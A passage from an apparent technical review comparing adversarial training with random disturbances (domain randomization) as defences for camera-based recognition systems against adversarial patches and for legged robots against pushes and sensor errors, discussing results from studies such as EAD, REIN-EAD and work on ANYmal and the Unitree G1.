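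EAD picks each view for its immediate benefit, and it sometimes returns to one it has already tried. A successor, REIN-EAD, plans over up to 16 views. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained it by trial and error with the reward

$$r_t=L_{t-1}-\gamma L_t ,$$

where $L_t$ is the error of the answer after step $t$ and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. When the rewards are added up with those weights over $H$ steps, the intermediate errors cancel:

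$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=L_0-\gamma^{H}L_H .$$

The agent can't affect $L_0$, the error after the first view, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the final error $L_H$. But it still gets feedback after every move, so it learns faster than it would from a single reward at the end. Unlike EAD's training, this method also works in simulators that can't calculate how a small camera movement would change the image.

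### Noise patches and patches optimised in advance

A difference between EAD and REIN-EAD affects whether random variation can replace adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained EAD on patches of pure noise, with every colour value drawn at random between its minimum and maximum. They argue that a large enough set of these patches will contain every patch an attacker could make.

That is true only in the limit. The training patches covered 10% of a 112 by 112 image, or about 3,760 colour values. The linear example had fewer values, and random patches still had almost no chance of coming near the optimum, so EAD almost certainly never trained on anything close to an optimised patch. If it resists such patches anyway, either it learned something general about patches from noise, or its protection comes mainly from the extra views.

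Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling needs very many samples to include enough harmful patches. They therefore optimised REIN-EAD's training patches only once, before training, and only against the fixed feature network. For faces, preparing about 50,000 training examples took about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards.

REIN-EAD's training falls between random variation and full adversarial training. The patches keep disturbing the features throughout training because the network that extracts those features never changes. But the patches are not updated to attack the current model, so they don't target weaknesses that develop in the parts being trained. Yang and colleagues call the method "adversary-agnostic" because it assumes no particular attack at test time. The patches are still optimised, however, so REIN-EAD's success doesn't show that random patches are enough.

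### How much the movement contributes

Both studies tested versions with some components removed. The table gives the percentage of impersonation attacks that succeeded. The EOT patches account for rotation and lighting in a flat image, while the 3D patches account for real changes of viewpoint, up to 15 degrees from the front. The adaptive attack optimises a patch for its average effect over random camera movements within the permitted range.

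| System | EOT patch | 3D patch | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one view | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Ordinary network, random views | 5.1 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| EAD's perception network, random views | 18.6 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| EAD with chosen views, no training patches | 4.1 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| EAD with noise patches | 3.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| REIN-EAD, no training patches | 3.2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
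| REIN-EAD with patches optimised in one step | 3.0 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| REIN-EAD with fully optimised patches | 1.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

The EOT patches are a poor test of these defences. They stopped working on an ordinary network as soon as the camera moved at random, so a low attack success rate with them is weak evidence of what EAD learned. The 3D patches, which the attacker had already optimised for many viewpoints, still succeeded 77% of the time.

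EAD combines views more usefully than averaging does, and it chooses them well. When trained without patches, it cut the success rate of 3D patches from 98% to 11%, which is about 95% of the reduction it achieved when trained with noise patches. For the adaptive attack, the share is 92%.

Noise patches still seem to have helped, reducing successful attacks by 36% for 3D patches and 47% for the adaptive attack. Fully optimised patches gave REIN-EAD similar reductions of 42% and 34%. The tests used only about 100 pairs of faces, so each of these differences amounts to between two and seven pairs. One-step optimisation did not help against 3D patches, which suggests that poorly optimised patches may be no better than none.

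The two kinds of training patch therefore look about equally useful, but the results come from two different systems. Testing a version of REIN-EAD trained on noise patches would make the comparison fair, but neither study includes this test.

### Attacks that take the movement into account

To test EAD against an attacker who knows about the moving camera, Wu and colleagues tried to corrupt its summary of earlier views, to make its policy keep the camera still, and to optimise a patch through all four steps at once. For dodging, the most successful attack averaged over random camera movements and worked 22% of the time. The attack through all four steps worked only 16% of the time, although it should have been stronger because it used the camera movements EAD actually made. Wu and colleagues suspect that its calculations became numerically unstable over so many steps.

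The adaptive attack on REIN-EAD achieved dodging in 8% of cases, while the ordinary 3D patch did so in 14%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary patch, so an adaptive attack that does worse can't be close to the strongest possible. Yang and colleagues also could not run the attack through the full system, because 16 steps needed too much memory.

A second test used scanned 3D objects in 176 classes, with a patch on each object's surface. The adaptive attack made far more difference in this test than in the first. The table compares REIN-EAD with defences that use a single view. Three of these, DOA, SAC and PatchZero, trained on optimised patches. DOA adversarially trains the classifier itself, while SAC and PatchZero train a second network, called a segmenter, to find and remove patches.

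| Defence | 3D patch, success (%) | Adaptive attack, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| DOA | 7.3 | 59.8 |
| SAC | 10.5 | 57.0 |
| PatchZero | 7.5 | 80.7 |
| REIN-EAD | 4.3 | 29.0 |

REIN-EAD was only slightly better than the others against patches it had not trained on. Its advantage was much larger under the adaptive attack, though it still failed 29% of the time, almost seven times its failure rate on the ordinary 3D patch. The camera also had much more freedom than in the face test. It could turn 90 degrees to either side or look straight down, and a patch on the front would be barely visible from some of those angles. Part of REIN-EAD's advantage may come from using such angles, which the limits in the face test were meant to prevent.

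More views don't help if the patch hides the features the classifier needs to recognize the object. When a patch covered a green doll's face, REIN-EAD kept classifying the doll as broccoli.

### Training a segmenter on noise or on optimised patches

The face tests also compare random and optimised training patches more directly, although neither study highlights this. Wu and colleagues trained the segmenters for SAC and PatchZero once on noise patches and once on patches optimised with EOT. The table gives the success rates of impersonation attacks. The "generated" patches come from an image generator, so they don't have to look like noise.

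| Defence and training patches | Generated patch | 3D patch | Adaptive attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, noise | 67.7 | 64.6 | 48.0 | 86.8 |
| SAC, optimised | 18.9 | 22.1 | 51.7 | 80.6 |
| PatchZero, noise | 59.4 | 45.8 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| PatchZero, optimised | 19.1 | 27.4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| EAD, noise | 5.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 90.5 |

Defences that have to recognise patches worked much better when trained on optimised patches than on noise. Training on optimised patches reduced the success of generated patches by about 40 to 49 percentage points. The benefit was less reliable under the adaptive attack, where PatchZero improved and SAC did not. SAC also became less accurate on clean faces. Against dodging, it did worse with optimised training patches than with noise on three of the four ordinary attacks. It had become better at finding patches but also more likely to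 cover the wearer's eyes and nose.

EAD trained on the same sort of noise as the weaker segmenters but did far better than any of them, so its success is poor evidence that training on noise helps.

Wu and colleagues also report that EAD beat adversarial training by a wide margin in the face test, where 90% of 3D patches still succeeded against DOA, an adversarial training method. But they optimised DOA's training patches in only ten steps of 2 brightness levels each, so no pixel could change by more than 20 levels out of 255 from its starting value. The test attacks in pixel space used 150 steps. In the object test, DOA trained with 30 steps of 8 levels and did well against everything except the adaptive attack. The face result therefore probably reflects weak training patches more than a general weakness of adversarial training.

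### Camouflage on simulated cars

Segmenters also find only the kinds of pattern they were trained to find. Yang and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator by putting patches on the sides of vehicles to hide the vehicles from a detector. Two of the attacks produced noisy patterns. A third, AdvCaT, used blotches of colour taken from the surroundings, like military camouflage. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over a range of IoU thresholds.

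| Defence | No patch | EOT patch | Universal patch | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| SAC, optimised patches | 79.3 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.1 |
| PatchZero, optimised patches | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

PatchZero removed nearly all the damage from noisy patches but almost none from camouflage. Its segmenter had been trained on noisy EOT patches and did not recognise the camouflage as a patch. SAC also found the noisy patches, but covered so much of the vehicle that the detector still missed it. The comparison included no adversarially trained detector, although PBCAT's training on optimised squares also helped against camouflage clothing.

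The patches barely affected REIN-EAD, but the test favoured it. The other defences had one image each, while REIN-EAD could move up to 60 degrees around the vehicle and combine what it saw. A car in traffic can't usually do that before deciding whether something is in its way. All 41 vehicle models in the test had also appeared in training, though in different locations, and Yang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the complete system in CARLA.

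EAD had more modest results in an earlier, harder CARLA test. Wu and colleagues trained it on computer-generated cars and tested it on 360 street scenes with patches on billboards. The patches lowered an ordinary detector's mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, depending on the attack. EAD raised it to between 39.3 and 39.5, so the extra views recovered roughly half of the loss. A simple smoothing filter reached 36.4 to 37.8 using a single image.

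## Legged robots: random pushes against a learned adversary

A walking robot can fall when someone pushes it, its sensors give the wrong orientation, or it receives a bad command. Developers usually prepare for this by adding random pushes and sensor noise in simulation. An attacker can use the same kinds of disturbance at the same strength, so random and adversarial disturbances can be compared more directly than in camera systems, where domain randomization rarely includes anything like an adversarial patch.

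*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A controller trained with random pushes still fell when a second network chose the pushes, even though that network could push no harder than the random pushes used in training.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary trains by trial and error against a fixed controller. At each time step it receives sensor readings and chooses the next disturbance, and it learns to maximise

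$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ equals 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. The term $r^{\text{aux}}_t$ adds rewards for tilting the body, shaking it or overloading its motors, which guide the adversary before it causes its first fall. In the last term, $\theta_i$ stands for the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network. Penalising large weights makes the disturbances change smoothly. Without this penalty, the disturbances jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

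An adversary rewarded only for lowering the controller's reward never made the robot fall. Much of that reward depends on things like keeping to the commanded speed, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly instead.

The hardest target was the controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in one step of 0.02 seconds. These limits are mild; Shi and colleagues measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees while a robot walked normally indoors.

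Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance toppled the robot, but any two together did. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. With orientation errors of at most 2 degrees, it stayed upright both in simulation and in reality. This attack changes data inside the robot, so a real attacker would need access to its software. The researchers treat it mainly as a way to find failures that could also happen by chance.

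### Random pushes as a control

They also compared learned pushes with random ones on a simpler controller trained without random pushes. The random tests used a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and short impacts. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary succeeded every time. The controller's lack of training with random pushes therefore explains almost none of the adversary's success.

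The adversary could change its push at every step, which may have given it an advantage over slowly changing random pushes. Another experiment suggests that an adversary can topple the robot without changing its push so often. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick, using pushes and false steering commands. Three succeeded, taking between 4 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes per second, with no access to the joint readings, toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average.

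### Training with random pushes

To test domain randomization directly, Shi and colleagues trained a controller under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. They then trained a new adversary against it, also limited to 100 N, which still made the robot fall. To measure how much randomization had helped, they lowered the adversary's limit until the robot stayed up. The randomized controller withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random pushes, so randomization gave partial protection.

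They hypothesize that independent random draws rarely form a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from a particular quarter of all directions. Random pushes will do this about once in a million attempts. A simulator running thousands of robots at once would produce some examples, but too few to affect the average that training maximises. For 20 pushes, the chance is about one in a trillion. An adversary can wait until the robot has lifted a foot and then keep pushing in the same direction.

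The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because Shi and colleagues did not count how often the random pushes caused falls in training. They also tested only one set of random forces. Others, such as pushes that persist or follow the robot's gait, might have prepared the robot better and narrowed the gap.

### Retraining on the adversary's disturbances

Shi and colleagues next fine-tuned the competition-winning controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They kept the share small because constant attacks can make a robot too cautious. A newly trained adversary failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. It kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly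 lost its balance. In simulation, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain, so the fine-tuning barely affected performance without attacks.

These results are encouraging, particularly because the attack was adaptive. But each training run tends to find only one way to topple the robot, so a failed search doesn't rule out others. Shi and colleagues showed this with a controller whose random training had left out sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right, and only another round of fine-tuning protected it against pushes in both directions. They did not fine-tune a controller for equally long on random disturbances alone, so extra training could account for part of the gain.

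A later experiment on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, compares random and learned disturbances more explicitly. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) let both kinds alter the same quantities, including sensor readings, motor commands and joint torques, within the same limits. Training penalized the adversary for every step on which it attacked, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one run, it did not disturb the robot on flat ground but attacked as the robot began to climb stairs.

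The percentage of simulated tasks that the robot completed was:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Random disturbances | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Learned attack | 97.4 | 95.7 |

A test with only random disturbances would have made the last two controllers look almost equally robust. However, Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new adversary against each controller. If they reused the one from adversarial training, the adversarially trained controller had already faced it, which may partly explain the 95.7%.

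Adversarial training also helped the real robot on difficult ground, with no attacker present. Over 20 trials on each of five terrains, the randomized controller succeeded in 64% of trials and the adversarially trained one in 90%. The largest gain was on stairs, from 45% to 85%. But the adversarially trained controller started from an already trained one, so it may again have had more training overall. Training against an adversary that attacked at every step was less useful, because it left the robot worse at walking undisturbed than training with randomization did.

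Work from 2026 mostly addresses related problems. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a filter that corrects a robot's actions as it walks. Under adversarial pushes of up to 50 N, a simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without the filter and in all 50 trials with it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts controllers to loads and slippery floors outside the randomized range, but does not involve an attacker. Searches for a particular legged controller's failures remain rare, according to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025).

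### Where randomization did as well or better

Two earlier comparisons in simulation are more favourable to randomization. Vinitsky and colleagues trained robots against one, three or five learned adversaries, which could add up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum command to each motor. They compared these robots with others trained under random mass and friction. In the final test, each part of the robot's body, and the floor, had either very high or very low friction. The average rewards were:

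| Robot | No disturbances | Randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |

Randomization did best on Ant and slightly better on average than adversarial training on Hopper. It failed on Half Cheetah, where the friction range suited it badly. On Hopper, randomization also had the better worst case. The randomized robot scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight tests, while the one trained against three adversaries scored over 2,000 in five tests and only about 600 in the other three.

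This result is understandable because the tests changed friction, which only the randomized robot had trained on. The training adversaries had interfered with the motors instead. Vinitsky and colleagues did not attack the randomized robots with a learned adversary, so their results concern unfamiliar physics and don't measure protection against an attacker.

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, tested controllers trained with random or adversarial disturbances against both kinds. Their adversary calculated which small change to the robot's state would make the controller respond with larger forces. When it disturbed a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the adversarially trained controller did better at the disturbance rates used in training, but the randomly trained one did better at higher rates. Under random disturbances, the adversarially trained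 controller was robust throughout, while the randomly trained one weakened as disturbances became more frequent. On a two-legged walker, both controllers withstood random and adversarial changes to the physics. Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether adversarial training brings a substantial benefit for changes of that kind.

Their two training methods were also more alike than the names suggest. The random method drew its changes to the robot's state from a range set by the adversary's calculation, so the changes were largest for the quantities that mattered most. For physical properties such as mass, the adversarial method started with a random draw and then adjusted it. The balanced pole has only four numbers to disturb, so random draws can come close to the worst case. The results are somewhat fragile, because performance varied so much between training runs that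 the researchers compared only the best of 15 controllers of each kind.

Adversarial training can do worse than randomization when the adversary is too strong. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, the adversary consistently chose forces that made walking virtually impossible, and the robots trained against it learned little. Randomization was adequate in one Hopper test, which counted only conditions where a well-trained robot could still score highly. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by setting realistic limits and attacking only 5% of the time.

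### What carries over to cameras

The tests by Shi and Zhang were more favourable to randomization than most camera experiments, because the random pushes in training were of the same kind and strength as the attack. If random pushes do not prepare a robot for optimised pushes of equal strength, random lamps are unlikely to prepare it for an optimised patch. Training on random disturbances of the same kind as the attack can still be enough, as it was for the lidar detector trained with random roof objects. But that attacker made one choice in advance and could not react to the detector.

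The adversary that toppled ANYmal adjusted its disturbances to the robot's movements, which a printed patch cannot do. Results from legged robots may therefore exaggerate the danger from printed patches. They are more relevant to attackers who can switch patterns, such as the operators who steered a wheeled robot with four digital patches.

The success of retraining may not carry over to image patches either. The adversary facing the competition-winning controller chose only a few numbers per step, while a patch has thousands of pixel values, so its failure to find a new weakness is better evidence of robustness than a similar failure with images. After training on optimised patches, Rao and colleagues' classifiers still made many errors when the attacker could make a new patch for every image.

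When someone pushes a robot, its joint sensors register the movement, so the controller can learn to counter it. A robot that relies on its camera may have no other reading to check the image against when it sees an adversarial patch. False orientation readings are more like a patch than a push in this respect.

Some walking robots place their feet using a height map of the ground, which is their nearest equivalent to an image. The competition-winning controller takes in 208 height measurements at a time. Shi and colleagues expect these measurements to be vulnerable too, but did not attack them. They also doubt that their method is the best way to produce disturbances with so many values. Zhang and colleagues attacked a height map by scaling and shifting its values, but did not report the effect separately from that of their other disturbances.
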